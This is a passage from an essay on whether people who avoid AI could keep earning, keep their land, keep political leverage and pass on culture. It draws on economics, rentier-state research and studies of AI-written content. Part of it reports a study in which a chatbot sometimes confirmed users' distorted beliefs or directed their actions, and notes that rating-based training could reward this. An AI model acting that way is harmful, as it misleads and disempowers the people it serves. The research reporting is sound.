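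The principle does not determine how much the person can buy with the proceeds. No customer will pay more for the person's plan than for an equally good one from the AI. If an hour of the AI's time costs 40 cents and it draws a plan in three minutes, its plan costs 2 cents, and the person earns at most 2 cents an hour. The person is still better off trading than not trading, but the income is too small to buy lunch.

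If an hour of the AI's time were worth $400, the same plan would sell for $20 and the person could live on the work. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases. The disagreement is about whether AI stays scarce. The fairly high wages in Restrepo's account depend on computing power having other valuable uses. But companies can keep building computers as long as an hour of AI sells for more than it costs to provide, which should push the price down towards the cost of the hardware, energy and land.

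Restrepo also argues that AI would have to do some of every kind of essential work, rather than specialising and leaving some essential occupations to people. A growing economy needs more of each kind, such as food production and transport, than a fixed number of people can supply. In the textbook model of trade in two goods, AI resembles a country so large that it makes both goods and sets their relative price, which its small trading partner, in this case people, has to accept.

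### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which also had a comparative advantage in something. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for horses. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to reach the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

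Petrol engines were different because they eventually did nearly all of a horse's jobs. Early tractors were too clumsy to weed a growing crop, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. But between 1910 and 1960 the country's horse population fell by about 85%. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they also needed stables, vets and much of the farmer's time. Many no longer did enough work to cover the cost of keeping them.

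People differ from horses in ways that could protect their wages. Engines outdid horses by a broadly similar margin at most of the work horses did, whereas AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead, or behind, at others. This makes AI a poorer substitute for people than engines were for horses, as in the fifth row of the table. People can also use new technology, which horses could not. Finally, people own the machines and can spend what they gain on other people's work, such as live music, nursing or handmade furniture, whereas the wealth that tractors created was not spent on hiring horses.

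These differences may not last. The gap between tasks could narrow as robots improve, much as tractors slowly became able to do the horse's remaining jobs. A company can also copy an AI system in minutes, while training a new worker takes about 20 years, so even a small advantage over people could lead companies to make many copies. Employment figures for 2026 are too mixed to show a clear trend.

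People who refuse to use AI give up the main tool that would raise other people's productivity, and in that respect they are much like the horse. But they may be better placed than anyone to sell to customers who want work done by people. A baker or music teacher who has never used AI can offer work done entirely without it, which a rival with an AI assistant cannot easily do.

Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The number of these jobs would depend on the tastes of people with money. If a small number of owners receive most of the income, their demand for human work would be limited, because each of them has time for only so many services, such as live concerts.

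### A farm that needs no wage

A family that grows its own food on its own land depends less on the labour market. In the formula, the same rise in rents that prices out tenants makes landowners richer, so the worry for such a family must be that it would lose its land.

In spring 2025, an unnamed company offered Ida Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres in Mason County, Kentucky, where she had lived since she was 16. It offered her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463 acres. Farmland in the county usually sells for about $6,000 an acre. Both women refused, Gioino (2026) reported in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*. Other farmers have also refused offers. Tim Grosser, also in Kentucky, turned down $10 million for a 250-acre farm, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026).

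Bare did briefly sign a contract, partly because she feared the company might use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public purposes in return for compensation. Money alone did not persuade her, but uncertainty about whether she could legally refuse nearly did. A tenant would have had even less say, because the landlord would have made the decision.

Families who keep their land still have to pay tax on it. At a rate of 1%, a 100-acre farm would owe $6,000 a year if officials valued it at $6,000 an acre, and $48,000 if they valued it at the $48,000 an acre Bare was offered. A family that sells a few vegetables could probably pay $6,000 but not $48,000. Many American states prevent the higher bill by taxing farmland on its value for farming, even if a developer would pay more. Abstainers in those states depend on that rule staying in place.

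Large companies can negotiate much better terms. *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks* (Bailey, 2026) describes a deal over the same Mason County project, which turned out to belong to Meta, the owner of Facebook. The county will formally buy the buildings and equipment and lease them back, which exempts them from local property tax for 40 years. Bailey, who writes for a policy research centre that opposes such tax breaks, estimates that Meta would otherwise owe the county and its schools about $59 million a year on the first building. Meta will instead pay them about $7 million, and the schools are guaranteed at least $10 million a year more from a tax on its electricity. The county and schools are giving up money that could have reduced the tax on farms, though the exemption does not by itself raise anyone else's bill.

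Inheritance may threaten family farms more than tax does. Suppose three children inherit a 100-acre farm and only one wants to work it. Buying out the other two costs $400,000 at $6,000 an acre and $3.2 million at $48,000. The farm grows no more food at the higher price, so its income cannot repay a loan that large. The other two could reasonably insist on a sale, since each would give up $1.6 million by letting the farm continue. Parents can leave the land to a trust that forbids selling it, but this binds children who might have good reasons to leave.

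Refusing to sell also does not stop the area around a farm from changing. The company in Mason County went ahead with land from other owners, and the data centre would stand next to the Huddleston farm. A family that keeps its fields can still lose the neighbours it shared machinery with and the feed merchant who needed twenty customers to stay in business.

So self-sufficiency protects people who already own land, as long as the law is on their side and each generation refuses to sell. It does very little for abstainers who would have to buy land. At $48,000 an acre, a 20-acre smallholding costs nearly $1 million without a house.

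### Living on property

Property other than farmland could also replace a wage. Barnett is broadly optimistic about people's welfare, as opposed to their wages, because they could live on investments, government payments or charity. On the figures used above, the economy produces 500 times as much as before. If feeding everyone once took 5% of output, it would now take about 0.04%, even if food were four times as expensive. Mass hunger in such an economy would be a failure of distribution, like the famines Sen described.

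Shares are a less secure substitute for wages than they look. When capital grows 1,000-fold in Barnett's formula, the income from each machine halves, just as the wage does. Capital as a whole earns 500 times more, but most of that goes to the owners of the new machines. A family that owned 1% of all capital and reinvested enough to keep that share would see its income grow by the same factor, but if it spent its dividends on food and kept only its original machines, its income would fall by half. Abstainers might also not want to own shares in the companies they are trying to live without.

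Landowners need some other income. In Song's model, each person's use of a scarce good such as land is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of the land. With equal weights, a family that owns an average plot but has almost no other income uses only half an average plot, because it has to rent out the rest to pay for everything else it needs.

A person without earning power also cannot rebuild after losing property. Today a farmer who goes bankrupt at 35 can take a job, save for some years and start again. If wages buy almost nothing, the loss from one fraud, lawsuit or failed investment is permanent for the farmer and the farmer's children. If 1% of property-owning families lost everything each year and none could earn it back, only 37% would still own anything after a century. Marriage, gifts and public payments would help some of the others, but each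 depends on somebody else's decision.

Families could spread the risk by holding several kinds of property, and insurance would cover some losses, but neither would help if a government confiscated what they owned. Barnett himself does not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Schemes to give everyone a share of AI's profits would widen ownership, but the income would be only as safe as the institution that paid it. People with no useful labour to withhold would have to rely on the law to protect their property.

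### What AI takes today

AI has so far taken very little land. Swartsell (2026), in *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky*, reported that Meta's project in Mason County would cover about 2,900 acres. A thousand campuses of that size would take about a third of 1% of the roughly 880 million acres of farmland in the United States. Data centres can raise the price of particular fields eight- or tenfold, mostly where the grid connection is good, without making farmland scarce across the country.

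Electricity is a more serious constraint. The first phase in Mason County is a 396-megawatt data centre, which would use about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year running constantly at full power. EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances* (2026) cites estimates by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, that the country's data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of its electricity. The laboratory's scenarios for 2028 range from 325 to 580 terawatt-hours. The upper figure is more than three times what data centres used in 2023 and equals about 14% of the country's total electricity use that year.

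Higher demand for electricity need not raise bills if power companies can build quickly, and a large new customer may even help pay for the existing grid. Otherwise, households bid against data centres for electricity and may also have to share the cost of new lines they did not need. These increases would add less to the household bills of an abstaining family with a wood stove and few appliances than to most, but the family would still pay more for goods that take a lot of power to make, such as fertiliser or glass.

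In the long run, AI is also most likely to compete with farming for land through its demand for energy. A hectare of good wheat yields about eight tonnes a year, containing roughly 30 megawatt-hours of food energy. A hectare of solar panels can supply several hundred megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If AI companies were willing to pay almost any price for power, many landowners would earn more from panels than from wheat. At present, there are plenty of roofs and deserts to use first, and other sources of power need much less land.

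AI's demand for memory chips has already made phones and computers more expensive. This shortage can ease because manufacturers can build more chip factories. Korinek and Suh expect chips and the equipment that makes them to be bottlenecks only in the short term. They think the more lasting limits will be things nobody can manufacture, such as certain minerals, and ultimately energy.

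## Whether governments would still need their citizens

Even a family that owns its farm outright needs the state to enforce its property rights and tolerate its refusal to use AI. One explanation for why governments do such things is that they depend on ordinary people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. A government that treats people badly may lose revenue, soldiers or cooperation. AI could eventually generate that revenue and do the work of the soldiers and office staff.

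The simplest reason governments need their citizens is money. Taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, so governments have a reason to want people educated and in work. This dependence also gives taxpayers some leverage. If a government raises 60% of its revenue from wages and a tenth of workers refuse to pay, it loses 6% of its revenue, which is probably enough to make it negotiate. If AI companies paid most of the tax and wages supplied only 5%, the same protest would cost the government 0.5%, and it could wait for the protest to end.

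Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police limit a government in two ways. They may overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, commandos in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Replacing soldiers and police with drones that obey whoever controls them would remove both limits, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it began. Engineers could design the drones to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more dependably than frightened young soldiers would, but somebody would still decide what counts as unlawful.

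Officials matter because they interpret the rules. A sympathetic inspector might accept a farm's handwritten records, while a hostile one might lose them, so an unpopular minority could do better under software that treats everyone alike. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI drafts and interprets the law, the law may become too complicated for people to follow without AI. This would be worst for abstainers, because even if the family kept all its current rights, it could need an AI lawyer to find out what they are.

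### What rulers gave in return for soldiers and taxes

The historical case comes largely from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he compared European states to protection rackets and their rulers to self-seeking entrepreneurs. Rulers wanted to win wars, so they took money, food and men from the people they controlled. Tilly stressed that they were not trying to create national states. People resisted, and rulers often found it easier to bargain with them than to fight them. In his account, many of citizens' rights began as concessions that rulers made in these bargains.

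*The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, another of Tilly's essays, opens in April 1793, when France was at war with Austria, Prussia, Britain and several other states. A demand for 300,000 more soldiers had just set off a revolt in the west of the country. That June, a new constitution promised almost all adult men the vote. The government was asking more of its people and offering them more, as Tilly would expect, but it suspended the constitution until peace came and never brought it into force.

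Later bargains that traded military service for the vote lasted longer. Britain began conscripting men in 1916 and two years later gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to servicemen from 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814 but still weighted votes by how much tax people paid until 1918, which suggests its rulers valued taxpayers' consent more than soldiers'.

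Public schooling fits the argument less well. Kulveit and colleagues describe it partly as a response to the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers, but they also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars and uprisings to teach children to obey. If states educated people because they feared them, a government with AI police would have less to fear and might lose that reason for running schools too.

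This history is suggestive, but it cannot show how much each cause mattered, because armies, factories, cities and newspapers all grew in the same period and any of them could have helped people win rights. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, objects that early European institutions mostly had to solve problems of cooperation, not coercion. Tilly's account also may not apply outside Europe. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that rulers account for their spending. Heavy taxes there produced revolts, but no pressure for democracy.

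People can also be essential yet have hardly any rights. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, and Qatar depends on foreign labourers who cannot vote. Being useful to a government gives people leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate without being ruined.

### Oil as a test

The governments of rentier states come closest to not needing their citizens. These states get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. Oil takes few workers to produce, and the profits can go straight to the treasury.

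In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, scored lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and each state's earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits seldom go directly to the state.

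The harm was greatest in poor countries. Ross estimated that an oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Ross found tentative support for several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which gives people less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country richer without the education and skilled work that help people organise. This last explanation applies less to AI, which is spreading first through countries where most people have already been to school.

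Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy when he compared each country only with its own past. This weakens the article's argument, because Saudi Arabia may be less democratic than Portugal for reasons that long predate its oil industry.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this kind of comparison. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil hindered democracy. They concluded that 45 of 53 states that relied on natural resources had either benefited or come to no harm.

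Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that its long time span had hidden a recent change. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Many of the 45 supposedly unharmed states had become more democratic, but less so than countries without oil.

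Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. That is a problem for proposals to tax AI companies and share the proceeds, because a government that did so would become more like a rentier state. A government that left the profits with the companies would avoid this, but its income would shrink as wages fell, and it might come to depend on the companies' goodwill.

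Later work has mostly found some effect. Lall (2017) filled in missing data with statistical estimates, and his results supported Andersen and Ross. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied a good deal by region. But Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence against a general effect and attribute the apparent one to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of harm when they did not account for the institutions those countries already had.

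Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that oil's most consistent effect is to help autocracies survive. Its effect on existing democracies is unclear, partly because so few of them have much oil. The most defensible claim is therefore narrower than the phrase "resource curse" suggests.

Norway is the best known of those few. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes, run the ministries and do military service. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a large income that doesn't come from taxing its people, but not that it could do so if it hardly needed them.

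Guyana, a much shakier democracy, has had oil money only since about 2020, but oil already provides over 37% of government revenue. After losing the 2020 election, its ruling party refused for five months to give up power. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) blame ethnic division and a winner-takes-all electoral system rather than oil, because the trouble began in 2018, before the money arrived. It is too early to know how the money will affect Guyana's democracy.

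### From oil to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring them money and can threaten their power. AGI would remove the first reason, because governments and companies would earn more by investing in AI than in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would gain nothing by paying for them.

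Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out. A state funded by AI would not need to do either. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

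The other reason, fear, can lead even an autocrat to spend on citizens' welfare. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had long-serving autocrats, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers spending on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

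AI could make that threat less credible. *The Intelligence Curse* describes how scarce bronze gave power to small elites in chariots, while iron could arm whole armies and spread power more widely. Cheap autonomous drones might reverse that change by letting a few people defeat a crowd. The fear is reasonable, although rebels may also be able to afford drones that a government can buy by the thousand.

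Citizens' power to vote is a stronger objection to the essay than their power to rebel. Democracies already spend heavily on people who bring in no money, such as pensioners, whose votes politicians compete for. Governments also support people too disabled ever to work, who are too few to decide most elections, so sympathy and principle must also affect spending. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are strong and that incentives do not determine everything, but they think incentives prevail in the long run.

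The treatment of pensioners doesn't quite prove that governments would look after citizens who don't work, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. If hardly anyone worked, the whole electorate would be like pensioners, with no leverage except their votes. Those votes would count only as long as the people who commanded the police and the drones accepted the result. At present, a president who ignored an election would need thousands of soldiers and clerks to go along with it.

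### How kings lost their power

Voting can also continue as a formality. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass the laws but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Britain's king is in a similar position. He has no say over taxes, although the tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

People who worry about AI disagree over how British kings lost their power. Some think they lost it gradually, as ministers did more and more in the king's name. If so, voters could lose control in the same way, without anyone taking it from them. Others think kings gave up power because of violence. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688, so later monarchs knew what could happen if they resisted. If they are right, voters have little to fear from AI that never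 uses force against them.

Both accounts are partly right. War and revolution settled whether a king could rule against Parliament, but most of what followed required no fighting. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708, and the power lapsed through disuse.

Neither view gives enough weight to the part money played. Charles I ruled without Parliament for 11 years, living on customs duties and other charges he could collect without its consent. In 1640 he had to call Parliament to ask for more money for a war with Scotland. With a large income from AI and soldiers who needed no pay, he might never have called it.

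Officials have one advantage over those kings. If AI is aligned with them, they can ask it whether they are losing control and tell it to hand decisions back. A minister who signs whatever the software drafts could still stop doing so. This is a strong objection to the idea that officials would gradually lose control and be unable to prevent it, provided that the AI answers to the minister. But a department might build AI to serve its own targets, such as lower costs or fewer complaints, and a new minister could find that AI as hard to redirect as any large bureaucracy. AI that obeyed one leader personally would avoid that problem but create a risk of dictatorship.

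### A small group that asks to be left alone

Abstainers have little leverage even now. If they were 1% of the population, earned half the average wage and paid tax at the same rate as everyone else, a government that raised 60% of its revenue from wages would get about 0.3% from them. No government would change its policies to keep so little. Their farms are safe mainly because the law that protects them also protects the majority's property, and the majority has a great deal of leverage. AI would therefore endanger abstainers mostly by reducing the majority's leverage.

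Being harmless may offer abstainers some protection. Governments mostly repress people who threaten them, and a community that wants neither political office nor a share of AI's profits threatens nobody. Tolerating it would also cost little. In the earlier example, land received a tenth of all income, so leaving 0.5% of the land to abstainers would cost at most 0.05% of output, however large the economy became.

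Even if the country could easily afford to leave a family on its farm, a company that wanted the land would have good reason to lobby for a compulsory purchase. If rents rose 500-fold, as in that example, land that now earns 4,000 a year would earn 2 million. The family would have nothing to withhold in return. The government would also have no reason to fear a few thousand smallholders, as Oman's rulers feared the people they spent money on.

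Being harmless has not always protected people from their government. Nazi Germany murdered around a quarter of a million disabled people who posed no danger to the state but whom its propaganda portrayed as a burden on it. No court or electorate was able to stop the government.

A government is less likely to attack people who abstain from AI if they are harmless, but their harmlessness gives it no reason to defend their land against anyone else. Their most useful allies may be neighbours who use AI every day but own a house or a field themselves, and would vote against any law that made it easier to take people's property.

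## Whether human culture could still be passed on

One generation of abstainers could live as they wished if they had their own land and a government that left them alone. Their children could carry on only if somebody taught them how. Much of what they would need to learn is culture: skills, songs, stories, manners and a language to share them in.

A fiddler who plays for village dances needs to earn enough from dances and lessons to keep playing. She also needs dancers who know the steps, listeners who understand the songs and their dialect jokes, and some local children who will spend years learning the tunes from her. If the money ran out, she might carry on unpaid for decades. But if no child learned from her, the tradition would end when she died, unless someone later pieced it together from recordings.

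AI could flood the market with so much music that new listeners never find hers. It could also offer the villagers music or company they prefer to a dance. Or the children could lose interest before they learn to play, even while their parents still fill the hall.

### Why harmful practices tended to die out

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out a theory of cultural evolution in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People copy recipes, beliefs and ways of working from one another, and whatever they copy most becomes more common. Some practices spread because they help people, and others because people find them hard to resist. Kulveit and colleagues draw on this theory to argue that the harm a practice could do used to be limited, because a practice that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them.

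Suppose 100 people hold a belief that makes them refuse medical treatment, and only 60 of them live long enough to pass it on. If each of the 60 persuades 1.5 others on average, the next generation has 90 believers. At the same rates, the one after that has 81, and the belief slowly dies out. If AI accounts do the persuading instead, and win over 150 new people for every 100 believers regardless of how many of those believers die, the belief keeps spreading.

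With earlier technologies, such as the printing press, people still had to write the message, decide it was worth printing and recommend it to a friend. AI can increasingly do all of this. It could also speed up the process, giving people less time to learn to recognise a new kind of manipulation, as they gradually did with spam email.

The old limit on how much a culture could harm its people was never very tight. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for about a thousand years without destroying the society that practised it. For now, AI content also depends on people, because they pay for the subscriptions and look at the adverts. A company whose videos ruined its viewers would eventually lose its income. The limit would loosen much further if AI systems became a large part of the audience and their owners no longer needed human customers.

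### What AI makes and what people notice

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from a public web archive, dating from 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' errors. Since January 2025 the share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

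Other estimates differ, mainly because researchers count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They did not correct for pages the detector had missed. The figure was over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center, so the higher figure may not hold for undated pages.

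Much of this text is on pages that few people are likely to see. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimated from a sample of 55,400 articles that AI writes about half of new English-language articles, a share that has changed little since early 2025. But Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that people wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. A high ranking does not prove that anyone read the article, and Graphite is a marketing agency that helps clients rank in search results.

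*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found a weaker contrast when it looked for whole sites consisting mostly of AI text. These were at least 20.9% of sites in the archive in early 2026, and at least 13.6% of the sites that the search engine Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025. Part of that gap may reflect growth in the share of such sites between the two dates.

AI writing may even attract attention on social media. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) covers 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. Posts with more AI writing drew more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. They were also longer and more likely to ask readers to comment or follow, so readers may not have been responding to the AI's prose.

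The gap between supply and demand is widest in music. The French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (Music In Africa, 2025). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), written for Deezer, reports that the figure had reached nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, real listening to AI music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

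Deezer helps keep the figure low by leaving AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. A service that promoted AI tracks might get them a much larger audience, and would save money if it owned them.

So the flood of AI music has probably cost human musicians very little in streaming royalties, at least on Deezer, which does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. They may have lost more elsewhere. Many musicians earn part of their living from adverts and background music, and Deezer's figures don't include café owners who switch to AI music. Deezer cites a study for CISAC, which represents societies that collect royalties, that estimates nearly 25% of creators' income could be at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in emphasizing the threat, but the fiddler could still lose her living long before AI music has many devoted fans.

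### Whether AI makes writing more alike

People who still do their own writing may produce less varied work if they get help from AI. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers preferred the stories by people who could get ideas from AI, but those stories were more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes similar results for argumentative essays and brainstorming.

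*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six such results, from 1,017 participants. AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but with so few results the true figure could plausibly be between 0.4 and 1.3. Essays that AI writes alone are even more uniform. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites experiments in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by the AI model GPT-4.

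The effect depends on which part of the work AI does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The researchers then scored each metaphor by how close its meaning was to the average of the others, so a higher score means less variety.

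| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. AI ideas made both groups' metaphors less varied and nearly erased the difference between the groups. When people supplied the ideas instead, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, but the explanations became more alike.

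Independent judges rated writers who had used AI ideas as more creative, so each writer had a good reason to accept such ideas. But the group's writing became less varied as a result, much as sensible individual choices led to the closing of the tax office counter.

Outside the laboratory the evidence is more mixed. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study by a team from Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive, which sampled websites in each of 33 months up to May 2025. As AI text increased, sites became more similar in meaning and more cheerful. But the researchers found no significant loss of stylistic diversity or factual accuracy, according to the abstract in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026).

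A novelist who never uses AI may find it easier to stand out if everyone else's books become more alike. A small culture is more at risk of losing its distinct style if its own members use AI to write. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research finding that AI help can pull culturally distinct writing towards the styles a model was trained on most. The fiddler's neighbours might still write songs about their village, but in generic phrases.

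Vocabulary is changing too. Bestvater and colleagues found that words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled in frequency on web pages since 2023. AI wrote some of those pages, so the increase alone does not show that people write differently. Speech is a better test. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, examines recordings of academic talks and podcasts. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, speakers began to say the words it uses unusually often more frequently. The podcasts are the stronger evidence, because a speaker giving a talk may be reading a script that AI helped to write.

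People have long picked up words from newspapers and television, and saying "delve" does no harm. The finding matters to abstainers mostly because avoiding AI would not keep its influence out of their homes, since their children would learn some of its language from people who use it.

### Company and advice

AI can also take over part of what friends and relatives do for one another. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes a report based on a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults. Of those who regularly used chatbots, 31% had turned to them for personal or emotional support, and a quarter had used them for meaningful conversation. Only a small minority used companion apps, which offer AI characters to befriend. Younger people were more likely to use chatbots for every purpose in the survey.

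Teenagers seem even keener. Common Sense Media, an American charity that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. Of these, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. But most users still spent more time with friends than with AI, so many were probably adding AI to their friendships rather than replacing friends with it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic employed two of the four authors.

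They looked for conversations in which Claude could weaken a user's grasp of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about being under surveillance. They also looked for users who let Claude make moral judgements for them, such as by accepting its verdict that a partner was "toxic", or who let it direct their actions, such as by sending a lover messages written entirely by Claude. They rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

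Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

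In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they regretted what they had done. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Companies that train AI on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged risky replies.

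In the conversations that users rated, risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. They also studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow what happened to anyone over months. The study is good evidence that few conversations are severely harmful, but much weaker evidence of how years of AI company affect a person.

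The study also counts losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see clearly or act on their own values. By that standard, a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing important. This is reasonable for judging a single user, but abstainers have more to lose because they want to pass skills on. If most people stopped comforting friends or settling quarrels themselves, children would have fewer people to learn these skills from.

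### Will people still want human work?

Many people say they prefer music made by people. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 41% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out (Wendel, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 2026). In another survey, the data company Luminate found that interest in AI music had declined, though about a third of people were indifferent to it (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026).

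This preference can protect musicians only if listeners know what they are hearing. In an earlier Deezer survey, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. In 2026, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but nearly 57% of people who joined Deezer that October already had some in their libraries. Deezer's planned filter will not cover songs made partly with AI, which are harder to detect, as its chief executive said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

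Live performance largely avoids the problem, because the audience can see who is playing. Chess is an encouraging example. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs now play far better than any person. Yet people still follow human champions and mostly ignore matches between computers. They seem to care about who is playing as well as how good the moves are.

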